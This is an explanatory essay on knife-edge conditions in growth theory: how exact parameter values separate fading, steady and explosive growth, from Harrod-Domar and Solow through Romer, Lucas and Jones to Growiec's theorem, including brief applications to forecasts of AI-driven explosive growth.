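# Knife-Edge Conditions and Explosive Growth in Economic Growth Models

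## What makes growth fade, hold steady or explode in a model?

A growth model is a set of equations that describe how an economy's output, capital, labour and technology change over time. Economists use these models to explain patterns like the steady rise of income per person in the United States, about 2% a year for the last century and a half, and to project future growth. Many of the models give steady growth only if one number in the equations has exactly the right value. If the number is a little lower, growth slowly fades, and if it is a little higher, output becomes infinite on a date that can be calculated.

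Economists have argued about this sensitivity since the 1990s. The argument became more important when forecasters applied the same equations to artificial intelligence. In some of these models, machines that do research make growth explosive, and some forecasters now take seriously the possibility that world output could grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times its current rate.

### Goods, machines and diminishing returns

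Output is everything an economy produces in a year, with each item weighted by its value. The usual measure is gross domestic product for a country and gross world product for the whole world. Gross world product also equals the number of people times their average income, according to an explainer from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Capital means machines, buildings and equipment, labour means workers, and technology means the stock of usable ideas, from crop rotation to chip designs.

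A goods production function links these inputs to output. One common form is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A technology. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly output responds to capital. Technology multiplies labour, so better ideas have the same effect as more workers.

Economists usually assume that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, since a country could build a second copy of every factory and staff it with a second workforce. Trammell and Korinek (2023) make this assumption in their survey of the literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Doubling capital alone raises output by less. With α = 1/3 and technology and labour set to 1, one unit of capital gives an output of 1, two units give 1.26, three give 1.44 and four give 1.59. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing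 returns. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains that workers are eventually fully occupied with the machines they already run.

This is why saving and investing cannot keep growth going in such an economy. Suppose people invest a share s of output and machines never wear out. With technology and labour still at 1, capital changes each year by

dK/dt = sK^α

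More capital means more output and so more investment, but this feedback loop is weak. When the capital stock has grown eightfold, investment has only doubled, so the percentage growth of capital has fallen to a quarter of what it was. For growth to continue, technology has to keep improving, though Trammell and Korinek make an exception for economies in which capital substitutes easily for labour. In the older growth models, and in most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson examined, the modellers assume that technology improves at a constant rate.

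### Ideas

From the late 1980s, economists such as Paul Romer tried to model where technology comes from. They started from the observation that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Many factories can use the same solar panel design at once, but a machine or a worker can be in only one place at a time.

Because ideas are non-rival, the country that copied all its factories could use the same ideas in the new ones, so its output doubled with technology unchanged. If technology doubles as well, output more than doubles, which means there are increasing returns to scale. With α = 1/3, output rises by a factor of about 3.2.

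Whether increasing returns make growth explode depends on which inputs rise with output. Inputs that do are called accumulable. Capital is the standard example, and technology is another if a richer economy does more research. In the formula above, doubling capital and technology while the workforce stays fixed exactly doubles output, so returns to those two inputs are constant. If population also rises with output, as Davidson thinks it did while food was scarce, all three inputs are accumulable. Doubling them multiplies output by 3.2, so each round of growth can be faster than the last. Davidson dates the end of this feedback to about 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose.

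The other half of the story is how fast research produces ideas. Economists describe this with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (existing ideas)^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how adding researchers at a given moment affects the output of new ideas. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they help one another enough. The exponent φ (phi) measures the effect of existing knowledge. If φ = 1, doubling knowledge doubles the number of new ideas the same researchers produce each year, so each percentage gain in technology takes the same effort. If φ is between 0 and 1, old ideas help less than proportionally, and each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. If φ is negative, the easy discoveries are gone, and accumulated knowledge makes the next one harder even in absolute terms. Many papers write φ as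 1 − β, where β (beta) measures how strongly returns diminish.

Romer's 1990 model has φ = 1. Groth (2010) calls that choice arbitrary in *A review of innovation-based growth models*, and the model's growth depends heavily on it.

### One equation, three outcomes

Hold research effort constant and write X for the stock of ideas. The idea production function shrinks to

dX/dt = aX^φ

where a is a constant. The capital equation above has the same shape, with α in place of φ. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the same equation for the capability of an AI system that improves its successors. Dividing both sides by X gives the proportional growth rate, aX^(φ−1), and the three outcomes follow from the sign of φ − 1. As X rises, the growth rate falls if φ is below 1, stays put if φ equals 1, and climbs if φ is above 1.

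The equation has an exact solution. For φ = 1 it is the exponential X₀e^(at), where X₀ is the starting value. For any other φ it is

X(t) = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)at]^(1/(1−φ))

When φ is below 1, the bracket increases linearly with time and X grows as a power of time. Ord lists cases such as linear growth at φ = 0 and quadratic growth at φ = ½. Growth fades in the sense that its percentage rate falls, but X keeps rising without limit.

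When φ is above 1, the term (1−φ)at is negative, so the bracket shrinks towards zero. The outer exponent is negative too, and X becomes infinite at the moment the bracket vanishes:

t* = 1 / [(φ−1) × a × X₀^(φ−1)]

That date is a finite-time singularity. Trammell and Korinek explain it with φ = 2. If the first doubling takes one period, the second takes half a period, the third a quarter, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into two periods.

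To compare the three cases, let a = 0.02 and let X start at 1, so that growth begins at 2% a year for any value of φ.

| Year | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 200 | 29 | 55 | 165 |
| 300 | 110 | 403 | 9,537 |
| 400 | 357 | 2,981 | 9.8 million |
| 500 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

For the first century the three paths look much alike. X first doubles after 35.9 years in the fading case, 34.7 in the steady one and 33.5 in the explosive one, and growth over the hundred years averages about 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.2%. In a real economy, wars and depressions would hide these differences, but the gaps widen over time. With φ = 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before, and growth falls to 1% a year by year 500. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into 500 years.

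When φ is closer to 1, the early paths are even harder to tell apart, but the eventual outcomes differ as much as before. After a century, X reaches 7.2 if φ is 0.99 and 7.5 if φ is 1.01, compared with 7.4 on the steady path. With φ at 1.01, X still reaches a singularity in year 5,000.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the equation in which separate improvements arrive at random times. Even an ideal observer, who sees every improvement and knows the starting rate, must record a minimum number of them before being able to tell whether arrivals are steady or accelerating. For slight accelerations, halving the acceleration per improvement raises that number by a factor of about 1.6. People watching actual research see only papers, product releases and patchy records.

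In the model of Li and colleagues, explosion is certain above the threshold and impossible at or below it, and randomness affects only the date. That date can be very uncertain. The formula for t* divides by φ − 1, so values of φ just above 1 imply very long waits. If a forecaster is sure that φ exceeds 1 but spreads some probability right up to that boundary, the average waiting time is infinite, even though the explosion is certain.

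### Knife-edges and balanced growth

Economists call a requirement like φ = 1 a knife-edge condition, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in parameter values can break it. In mathematical terms, the set of values that meet it has an empty interior. The single point 1 is such a set because every interval around it contains other numbers. A condition on two parameters, such as φ + λ = 1, can be met by infinitely many combinations, but these form a line in the plane, which has no area, and almost any small change leads off it. The ranges φ < 1 and φ > 1 are not knife-edge conditions, because any value in either range can change slightly and remain in that range.

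The knife-edge condition makes possible a balanced growth path, on which every variable grows at its own constant rate. Groth writes that a "hair's breadth" deviation from the condition changes the dynamics completely, in a way that depends on the direction of the deviation. Jakub Growiec has proved that the same problem arises in a wide class of growth models.

The result above depends on constant research effort. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, technology can grow steadily with φ below 1, because the extra researchers make up for the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If φ equals 1, a growing research workforce makes growth accelerate. For example, if λ is also 1, the number of researchers grows 2% a year and technology starts growing at 2%, then the growth rate of technology doubles about every 35 years. It passes 30% a year after about 137 years and keeps rising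 without limit, but technology is still finite at every date.

Growth is super-exponential if its rate rises without limit, whether or not it ends in a singularity. Trammell and Korinek, following Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, call such growth a Type I growth explosion if it has no singularity and a Type II if it does. The equation dX/dt = aX^φ with constant a allows only Type II, but Ord shows that other forms of feedback equation also allow Type I.

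### Two meanings of "explosive"

Forecasters define "explosive growth" by how fast output grows. Davidson sets the threshold at growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a slump does not count. At 30% a year, output grows to nearly 14 times its starting level in a decade. Potlogea and Ho, in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), compare that prospect with the view of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% in total to American output over ten years.

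Theorists more often use "explosive" to describe a kind of growth path. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) call growth explosive when feedback loops overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained proportional rise in the growth rate of technology and mentions a singularity as another reasonable definition. In that model, the same conditions produce both.

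Evidence that growth will be fast is not automatically evidence that it will accelerate, or the reverse. A forecaster would call an economy explosive if it grew by 30% every year for ever, though its growth rate would never rise. The φ = 1.1 path in the table is on course for a singularity from the first day, but its growth does not reach 30% a year until about year 467, when X is more than five hundred billion times its starting value.

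Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve with φ = 2 to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the world's population was still finite. Modellers expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*, perhaps because of a physical limit, and they defend its fit up to that point. Output or capability could still rise enormously in that period, so which side of the boundary a model falls on matters even to someone who dismisses the singularity.

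In a full model, whether growth fades, holds steady or explodes depends on the exponent on X once all the feedback is counted, which is seldom φ alone. Suppose φ is 0.3, so that ideas get harder to find, and λ is 0.8. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent is 0.3 and growth fades. If the technology is instead software that does research, research effort rises in proportion to X. The two exponents then add up, dX/dt becomes proportional to X^1.1, and growth explodes, as in the last column of the table. Ideas are as hard to find as before, and only the assumption about who does the research has changed. Ord shows that recent models of AI research get their singularities from this change.

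## What did Solow and Jones object to in endogenous growth models?

The problem of exact values arose in growth theory long before economists argued about φ. In the first modern growth models, which Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar published in the 1930s and 1940s, growth was steady only if four numbers happened to satisfy an exact condition. Robert Solow found a way to avoid this requirement in 1956. The problem returned thirty years later in a new generation of models, and Solow (1994) explained in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* why this bothered him.

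### Four numbers that have to agree

Suppose output is always proportional to capital, so that Y = AK. Here A no longer stands for technology but for the output from each unit of capital, which is constant. If people invest a fixed share s of output, the capital stock grows by sAK a year, so capital and output both grow at the rate sA.

The workforce imposes a separate requirement. If output per worker rises at the rate g and the number of workers at the rate n, output has to grow at g + n to keep the same share of people employed. Both conditions hold only if

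sA = g + n

If a country's capital is worth three years' output (A = 1/3), labour productivity grows by 2% a year (g) and the workforce by 1% (n), the country must invest exactly 9% of its output to keep unemployment constant. If it invests 12%, output grows by 4% a year and employers need 2% more workers each year, but the workforce grows by only 1%. An unemployment rate of 5% then falls to zero in about five years, and the country runs out of labour. If it invests 6%, the number of jobs stays the same while the workforce grows, so unemployment rises by about a percentage point a year.

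Solow objected that the four numbers come from unrelated sources, so they would match only by chance. Capitalist economies have slumps and labour shortages, but they do not spend most of their history with either one steadily worsening. He also thought the model made faster growth suspiciously easy. A poor country with plenty of rural labour could permanently raise its industrial growth rate just by investing more, and it is hard to see why more countries did not do so.

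Solow's 1956 model lets output per unit of capital, A, change. When workers are scarce, wages rise relative to the cost of machines, so firms use more machines per worker. Each added machine then produces less because of diminishing returns. In the country that invests 12%, A falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and the condition holds without needing a coincidence. But in this model, a country that starts investing more grows faster only for a while, and the model doesn't explain how fast technology improves. Solow granted there was some truth in this criticism.

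### Exactly constant returns to capital

Endogenous growth theory was an attempt to explain lasting growth within the model. Its simplest version, the AK model, goes back to Y = AK but defines capital more broadly, to include workers' skills and sometimes knowledge. Charles Jones's *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995) examines a version in which output is proportional to K^α × H^(1−α), where K is physical capital and H is human capital, meaning skills. People can accumulate both, and the two stocks grow in step. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both stocks doubles output, so diminishing returns don't slow growth.

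Income per person can then grow forever even if the population does not. Economists call this fully endogenous growth. Saving more raises the growth rate permanently, as it did in Harrod's and Domar's models. Solow described this line of work as a return to Domar with "bells and whistles".

Solow's main complaint was that the exponent on capital, broadly defined, has to be exactly 1. Robert Lucas, one of the founders of the new theory, had already pointed out that slightly diminishing returns would end permanent growth. Solow had not seen anyone acknowledge what slightly increasing returns would do, so he worked it out.

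Let output be K^1.05. A 20% rise in capital then raises output by just over 21%, a difference from constant returns so small that economists might never detect it. If people invest a tenth of output, capital follows the feedback equation from the previous section, with 0.05 in place of φ − 1. Solow started from a capital stock worth one year's output and found that output becomes infinite after

1 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years

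These figures make the date earlier because they imply that capital initially grows at 10% a year. If capital is worth three years' output, which is closer to the figure for a rich country, growth starts at 3.3% and the singularity comes after 600 years. Solow said that nobody should take such dates literally.

On Solow's figures, delaying the explosion for a million years would require an exponent of about 1.00001, which no data could distinguish from 1. He used this to answer the possible defence that returns increase so slightly that the explosion is remote. To expect luck of that kind, he wrote, you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy". This is the core of what economists call the linearity critique: steady growth needs an exactly linear equation, and the modeller gives no reason for the exact value.

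Solow thought the model's defenders could have answered him with evidence. If the data had strongly supported constant returns, economists would, in his view, have had to look for a reason why returns must be constant. But he judged the evidence to be weak and, if anything, to point the other way.

### Where Lucas and Romer put the exact value

In the model that Lucas set out in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), people divide their time between producing goods and acquiring skills. Skill grows according to

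dH/dt = constant × H^ζ × share of time spent learning

The exponent ζ (zeta) plays the same role as φ. If ζ is below 1, skill growth slows toward zero even if people study all day. If ζ equals 1 and full-time study would raise skill by 5% a year, people who spend two-fifths of their time studying raise their skill by 2% a year indefinitely.

Lucas took ζ = 1 from an earlier model by Hirofumi Uzawa, and said openly that he found it attractive because it gave sustained growth without any outside source. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) argues that Lucas was clearly justifying an assumption by its result. That is a little harsh, because Lucas also discussed evidence. People learn quickly when young, then more slowly, then hardly at all, which looks like diminishing returns, but Lucas answered that older people have less reason to study because they have fewer years left to use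 a new skill. Sherwin Rosen had shown in 1976 that ζ = 1 is consistent with data on individual earnings.

Evidence about individuals cannot show whether growth lasts for centuries, though, because people's skills die with them. Lucas noted that if parents passed nothing on, a family's skill would stay constant across generations. To get lasting growth, he had to assume that children start at a level proportional to what their elders have reached. This is another exactly linear relationship, and Rosen's earnings data do not test it. If doubling the parents' skill raised the children's starting point by only 90%, growth would fade.

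Paul Romer's 1990 model has its knife-edge condition in the equation for research. New designs per year equal a constant times the skilled labour in research times the stock of existing designs, so φ, the exponent on that stock, is exactly 1. Romer believed that more researchers produce more designs, and that accumulated knowledge makes each researcher more productive. In his example, an engineer today can draw on a century of solved problems that an equally educated engineer a hundred years ago could not. For knowledge to raise productivity in this way, φ only has to be positive. Romer called setting φ = 1 an assumption about functional form, made largely because it simplified the analysis. He wrote that unbounded growth in the model was closer to an assumption than a result.

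Romer gave two further reasons. He saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out, and he thought that assumptions about the far future mattered little for his question of how policy and markets affect growth. The second reason has some merit. With constant research effort and growth starting at 2% a year, φ = 0.95 lowers growth to about 1.7% after 150 years, and φ = 1.05 raises it to about 2.4%. Growth can therefore stay roughly steady for 150 years without φ being exactly 1, but φ must be close to 1, and Romer's argument about engineers gives no reason for that either.

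Solow found the same choice implicit in how economists describe an innovation. Suppose firms make two innovations a year. If each one raises productivity by 1%, growth stays at about 2%, and after a century productivity is 7.3 times its starting level. If each one instead adds a fixed 1% of the starting level, productivity only triples in a century, by which time growth has fallen to 0.7%. Solow did not know which assumption was better, but he objected to choosing the first, more powerful one and then treating lasting growth as a discovery. Still, he considered models of research the most promising part of the new theory, and he advised economists to look for the right equation in case studies of industries and inventions.

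### What happened when research effort rose

Jones tested the models against data. In fully endogenous models, a permanent change in whatever drives growth should permanently change the growth rate, but the growth rate of the United States has hardly changed. A trend line fitted to US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 is only about 5% above the actual figure. So either the supposed causes of growth had also changed little, or their effects had happened to cancel out.

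The AK model predicts that a permanent rise in the investment rate permanently raises growth. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, spending on machinery and equipment rose from just over 4% of output to more than 7% in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and from about 3.5% to more than 9% in Japan. Growth did not increase, and in several countries it fell. Jones also estimated that permanently raising total investment by one percentage point of output makes output per person about 1% higher in the long run, with nearly all of the gain coming within six years. In an AK model with A at 1/3, the same change would add a third of a percentage point to growth every year, leaving output 18% higher after fifty years.

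The evidence against research-based models was stronger. In Romer's equation the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort, which Jones measured by counting scientists and engineers working in research and development. Their number rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s in the United States, and from about 120,000 in 1965 to more than 400,000 in 1987 in Japan. If American technology was improving by 2% a year in 1950, the equation implies that it should have been improving by nearly 10% a year four decades later.

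Jones looked at data on total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not account for. Its growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and slowed in France and Japan.

Growth rates vary from year to year, which makes small changes hard to detect. By Jones's figures, American growth could have been as much as 1.9 percentage points faster after 1950 than before 1929 without the difference being distinguishable from normal variation. A fivefold increase is far outside that range. Looking at single countries might also mislead, because ideas cross borders, but the number of researchers rose in all four countries, so the equation still fails when they are combined.

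The count of researchers is easier to question. A year earlier, Solow had pointed out that many improvements come from production workers, process engineers and even customers, and that research budgets may miss them. If so, total effort rose less than fivefold. But it could have stayed flat only if this informal work shrank while official research grew. Researchers may also have spread themselves over a growing number of products, an idea that other economists later used to defend fully endogenous growth. Romer's original equation, with φ = 1 and a simple count of researchers, does not fit the data.

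### Steady growth with φ below 1

Jones's other 1995 paper, *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept most of Romer's model but changed the exponent φ. Horii quotes Jones as calling φ = 1 "a completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns" and says he regarded φ = 0 as the most natural case.

Let A stand for technology again and R for the number of researchers. Dividing the idea production function by A then gives the growth rate of technology:

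growth rate = constant × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and the bottom at 1 − φ times the growth rate of A. In the long run the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so R grows at n, and

long-run growth of technology = λn / (1 − φ)

Jones derived the formula for the case λ = 1. In his model, income per person grows at the same rate as technology. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because it comes from research but continues only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

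If the population grows by 1% a year, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the formula gives technology growth of 2% a year. Over 70 years the number of researchers doubles and technology quadruples. Each percentage gain then takes twice as many researchers, and twice as many are available, so growth stays at 2%. If technology temporarily grows by 3% a year, the difficulty of each percentage gain rises by 1.5% a year while the number of researchers rises by only 1%, so growth slows back towards 2%. Steady growth doesn't require an exact value of φ. With φ = 0.4 growth would settle at 1.7%, and with φ = 0.6 at 2.5%.

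Because long-run growth depends only on λ, φ and population growth, subsidies for research cannot change it, but they can greatly raise the level of technology. If a government permanently doubled the share of people doing research in this example, growth would speed up for a time and then return to 2%, leaving technology four times as high as it would otherwise have been.

The same formula implies that growth fades when the population stops growing. If the number of researchers stays constant, the 2% rate in the example falls to 1% after a century. Rich countries have postponed this by moving more workers into research. The number of American researchers rose by about 4% a year over the period Jones studied, much faster than the population. A country cannot keep raising the share of its people who do research forever, and Horii notes that Jones's theory therefore predicts a permanent slowdown.

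### Three complaints that economists often merge

The critique is that these models rely on an unexplained parameter value, conflict with the data, and imply a scale effect. The scale effect in Romer's model is that a country with twice as many people, and the same share of them in research, grows twice as fast. If φ = 1, a growing population therefore makes growth accelerate, as the previous section showed. Romer avoided this by holding the population constant, so his steady growth path depends on two exact values, φ = 1 and zero population growth.

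The scale effect is separate from the knife-edge problem. Lucas's model also requires an exponent of exactly 1, but its growth rate depends on the share of time that people spend learning, so a larger population does not raise it. Avoiding the scale effect does not make a model fit the data, however. Jones cites figures showing that average schooling among American adults aged 25 and over rose from 9.3 years in 1950 to 12.6 in 1986, but growth did not rise with it. This comparison is rougher than the one with researchers, because years of school account for only part of what people learn.

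| Model | Exponent must be exactly 1? | Does a larger population grow faster? | What rose while growth did not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK | Yes, on capital | No, in the version Jones tested | Investment |
| Lucas | Yes, on skill | No | Schooling |
| Romer | Yes, on ideas | Yes | Number of researchers |
| Semi-endogenous | No | No, but it becomes richer | Number of researchers, as the model allows |

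Population size still matters in the semi-endogenous model. Jones (1998), in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?*, explains that a change in population generally affects either the growth rate or the level of income, because everyone can use the same idea at once. In the example above, doubling the population eventually quadruples technology. The relevant population is everyone who contributes to a shared stock of ideas, so the result does not imply that India should be richer than Switzerland.

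A better measure of research effort might reconcile φ = 1 with the data, but Solow's theoretical objection would remain until someone gave a convincing reason for exactly constant returns. That reason alone would not explain the flat growth rates. Jones chose φ below 1, which fits the data, removes the effect of size on the growth rate, and avoids the need for a special value of φ. But steady growth lasts in his model only if the population grows at a constant rate. This assumption is also a linear equation, dL/dt = nL, with an exponent of exactly 1 on population. Jones later argued that every model of steady growth needs a condition of this kind.

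## Can any model of steady growth do without a knife-edge condition?

*Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) argues that any model of sustained exponential growth needs a knife-edge condition somewhere. This follows almost directly from the definition of exponential growth. If X grows by 2% every year, then dX/dt = 0.02X, with X raised to the power of exactly 1. Some equation or combination of equations in the model has to reduce to this form. *Population and Ideas* (Jones 1998) describes endogenous growth theory as a search for the right linear equation. Economists had tried the equations for capital, skills and ideas, and Jones proposed the one for population.

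If Jones is right, an exact value somewhere in a model is not enough reason to reject the model. Critics have to compare the reasons economists give for their exact values, and some reasons may be much better than others.

### Why constant growth rates require an exact condition

The exact condition can be hard to spot when it is spread over several equations. Suppose that chemistry (A) and engineering (B) each advance with the help of the other:

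dA/dt = constant × A^0.6 × B^0.4

dB/dt = constant × A^0.4 × B^0.6

Growth can be steady even though neither field has an exponent of 1 on its own knowledge, because doubling both stocks of knowledge doubles the number of ideas each field produces. Growth explodes if one of the 0.4s becomes 0.41 and fades if it becomes 0.39. In 2000, Chol-Won Li extended the linearity critique to models with two research sectors. Christiaans then proved in *Types of balanced growth* (2004) that a steady state generally depends on knife-edge conditions.

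Jakub Growiec published a more general theorem in 2007. It covers models with any number of variables, such as capital, skills, ideas and people. Write X for the whole list of variables. The model's equations give each variable's growth rate as a function of their current values:

growth rates = F(X)

On a balanced growth path, F(X) must stay the same from year to year, even though X itself is changing.

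The next step uses the Jacobian of F, a square table with a row for each growth rate and a column for each variable. Each entry is the effect of a small increase in one variable on one growth rate. Multiplying the entries in a row by the speeds at which the variables are changing, and adding up, gives the speed at which that growth rate is changing. On a balanced path the answer must be zero in every row:

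J(X) × dX/dt = 0

Since the economy is growing, dX/dt is not zero, so the variables are moving in a direction that leaves all the growth rates unchanged. A square matrix for which such a direction exists is singular, meaning its determinant is zero. Almost any small change in the entries makes the determinant nonzero, so balanced growth requires a knife-edge condition.

With one variable, the table has a single entry. If dX/dt = aX^φ, the growth rate is aX^(φ−1) and its slope is a(φ−1)X^(φ−2), which is zero only if φ = 1. For chemistry and engineering, the determinant is proportional to (1 − 0.6)² − 0.4 × 0.4, which is zero only because the exponents in the two equations match.

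Jones's semi-endogenous model has two variables, technology and population, if a fixed share of people do research. The entries are easiest to read in percentages, which do not affect whether the determinant is zero:

| | Effect of 1% more technology | Effect of 1% more people |
|---|---|---|
| On the growth rate of technology | Falls by (1 − φ)% of itself | Rises by λ% of itself |
| On the growth rate of population | None | None |

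Population grows at the constant rate n, so the second row contains only zeros. That makes the determinant zero for every value of φ and λ, which is why Jones didn't need to assume φ = 1. The first row determines technology's growth rate, g. The two effects cancel if (1 − φ)g = λn, the formula from the previous section.

Now suppose that crowding slightly slows population growth, so that its annual rate is 1% × (1 − L/100), where L is 1 today. The population can then never exceed a hundred times its present size. The second row now has a small negative entry, and the determinant is zero only if φ is 1. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, technology growth starts at 2%. It is 1.98% after a century and 1.9% after two, but it falls to 1.3% after 500 years and 0.4% after 1,000. A small change in the other direction also rules out steady growth. If the number of people added each year is proportional to L^1.01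 instead of L, and the population initially grows at 1% a year, it becomes infinite after 10,000 years.

### Do people reproduce in proportion to their number?

Jones defends the exact value in this model by calling it a fact of nature that "people reproduce in proportion to their number". Proportional reproduction does not make anyone richer by itself, so Jones combines it with the increasing returns that come from non-rival ideas.

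This is a better reason than anyone had given for φ = 1. Two identical towns have twice as many births as one, just as two identical factories have twice the output. No comparable argument implies that laboratories with twice as much knowledge to draw on make exactly twice as many discoveries. Christiaans's results also favour Jones in one respect, because once a modeller accepts a linear population equation, semi-endogenous models without scale effects are the only ones that need no further knife-edge condition.

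But the argument about towns only shows that births are proportional to population at a given birth rate. Population growth equals some rate times the number of people by definition, and it is exponential only if that rate stays the same as the world becomes more crowded and richer. Solow doubted in 2003 that it does, because birth rates probably depend on population size and social and environmental limits can make population follow an S-shaped curve. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, adds that such curves are the best model for isolated animal populations, and asks whether people are any different.

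A few years earlier, Growiec (2006) had raised a more specific problem in *Fertility choice and semi-endogenous growth*. When parents choose how many children to have, the population growth rate depends on their preferences. Growiec found that, in the usual framework, lasting growth then requires the intertemporal elasticity of substitution to be exactly 1. This elasticity measures how readily people postpone consumption when saving earns a higher return. It also determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer.

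In a simple case, the elasticity determines how the number of children parents want changes as wages rise. Raising a child takes time, and when wages double, the same hours cost parents twice as much consumption. If the elasticity is 1, each unit of consumption is now worth half as much to them, so the sacrifice feels the same and they want as many children as before. If the elasticity is ½, each unit is worth a quarter as much, so the sacrifice halves and they want more children. If it is 2, the sacrifice grows by 41% and they want fewer. Population growth therefore drifts as incomes rise unless the elasticity is exactly 1. Growiec regarded the assumption that it is 1 as the ultimate source of long-run growth in these models, and concluded that policies to encourage childbearing have long-run effects only in this exact case.

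This reply is strong against the claim that biology settles the matter, but it depends on how the modeller describes parents' preferences. In a 2007 revision of the paper, Growiec multiplied the population term by the consumption term and located the source of growth in the population equation, as Jones had. The new form brought technical problems, including that the path that satisfies the usual conditions for parents' best choice may not be the best one.

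Recent birth rates make it even less plausible that proportional growth is a law of nature. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) points out that women in high-income countries have fewer than two children on average and that the world's population may eventually decline. In standard models, living standards then stagnate as the population shrinks toward zero. In the example with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, if technology starts by growing 2% a year and the number of researchers shrinks by 0.5% a year, technology can never exceed nine times its starting level.

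Groth suggests that the exact value could also come from the depletion of a natural resource. The remaining stock of a mineral falls each year by the amount that people extract. If they always extract 2% of what is left, the stock shrinks exponentially, and the linear equation is only accounting. Groth argues that models in which growth depends on such resources need no problematic knife-edge condition. The accounting is uncontroversial, but as with births, it yields a constant rate only if people's behaviour keeps the rate constant.

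### Regular growth

Another way to avoid a knife-edge condition is to stop requiring exponential growth. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, proposed a wider family of paths called regular growth. On these paths the growth rate may fall, but the percentage rate at which it falls must be a fixed multiple, β, of the growth rate itself. With β = 0.5, for example, an economy growing at 2% a year has a growth rate that is shrinking by 1% a year, so after a year it is about 1.98%.

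These are the paths that the feedback equation dX/dt = aX^φ produces when φ is at most 1, with β = 1 − φ. As β becomes very large, the path approaches complete stagnation. If X initially grows at 2% a year, after a century it is 7.4 times its original level for β = 0, four times for β = 0.5, three times for β = 1 and 2.2 times for β = 2. X rises without limit in all these cases, and Groth and colleagues used this to correct economists who had treated anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation. They considered negative values of β, which produce a singularity, only as a description of temporary phases.

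Groth and colleagues fitted regular growth paths to income per person in several rich countries after 1950 and described the fit as remarkable. The estimates of β range from 0.17 for Britain to 1.43 for Germany. Germany's fitted growth rate starts at 12.4% in 1951 and falls to about 1.3% within fifty years. However, Germany was rebuilding after a war and adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so its slowdown is weak evidence of how hard new ideas are to find. A β eight times as large as Britain's is also hard to interpret as a property of research.

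Groth and colleagues' theoretical example is Jones's model with a constant population. An imaginary planner decides how much of the workforce does research and how much the economy saves. If φ is 0.5 and α is 1/3, then with the goods production function used earlier, technology eventually rises with the square of time and output with time to the power 2.5. This growth doesn't require a special value of φ, and Groth and colleagues presented it as a way to remove a largely arbitrary knife-edge restriction.

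But the example also sets two other values to exactly zero, population growth and the rate at which the planner discounts the welfare of later generations. If the planner discounts the future at all, research winds down as its returns diminish, and income stops rising. Groth and colleagues cite Frank Ramsey's view that favouring earlier generations is ethically indefensible. That is a reason for a planner to choose a discount rate of zero, but it is not evidence that households and firms do so.

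Growiec's 2010 paper proves that regular growth always needs an exact condition. For example, suppose β = 0.5 and knowledge grows according to dX/dt = 0.02X^0.5 from a starting level of 1. If people also forget 0.1% of what they know each year, knowledge approaches a ceiling of 400 rather than rising forever. If knowledge instead gains an extra 0.1% a year, growth eventually becomes exponential.

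Leaving β open does not remove the knife-edge condition. Exponential growth requires a constant growth rate, and regular growth requires a constant ratio between the growth rate and the speed of its decline. A modeller could let that ratio vary too, but would then have to specify how it varies. Growiec describes this as pushing the restriction "one level deeper". Growiec's result covers any sufficiently smooth growth pattern that the modeller fixes in advance, including the S-shaped curves of population biology and some faster-than-exponential paths.

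The proof is to add a tiny constant to one equation of a model that produces the desired path exactly. The old path then no longer satisfies that equation, however small the constant is. So every model that produces the path is arbitrarily close to models that don't.

### Exact growth for ever and rough growth for a century

This argument is so general that it applies to almost any exact prediction. A planet would follow an exact ellipse around the sun only if no other planet pulled on it, but ellipses are still useful for predicting where planets will be next year because the error grows slowly. The usefulness of a steady-growth model likewise depends on how quickly its error grows when the knife-edge condition doesn't hold exactly.

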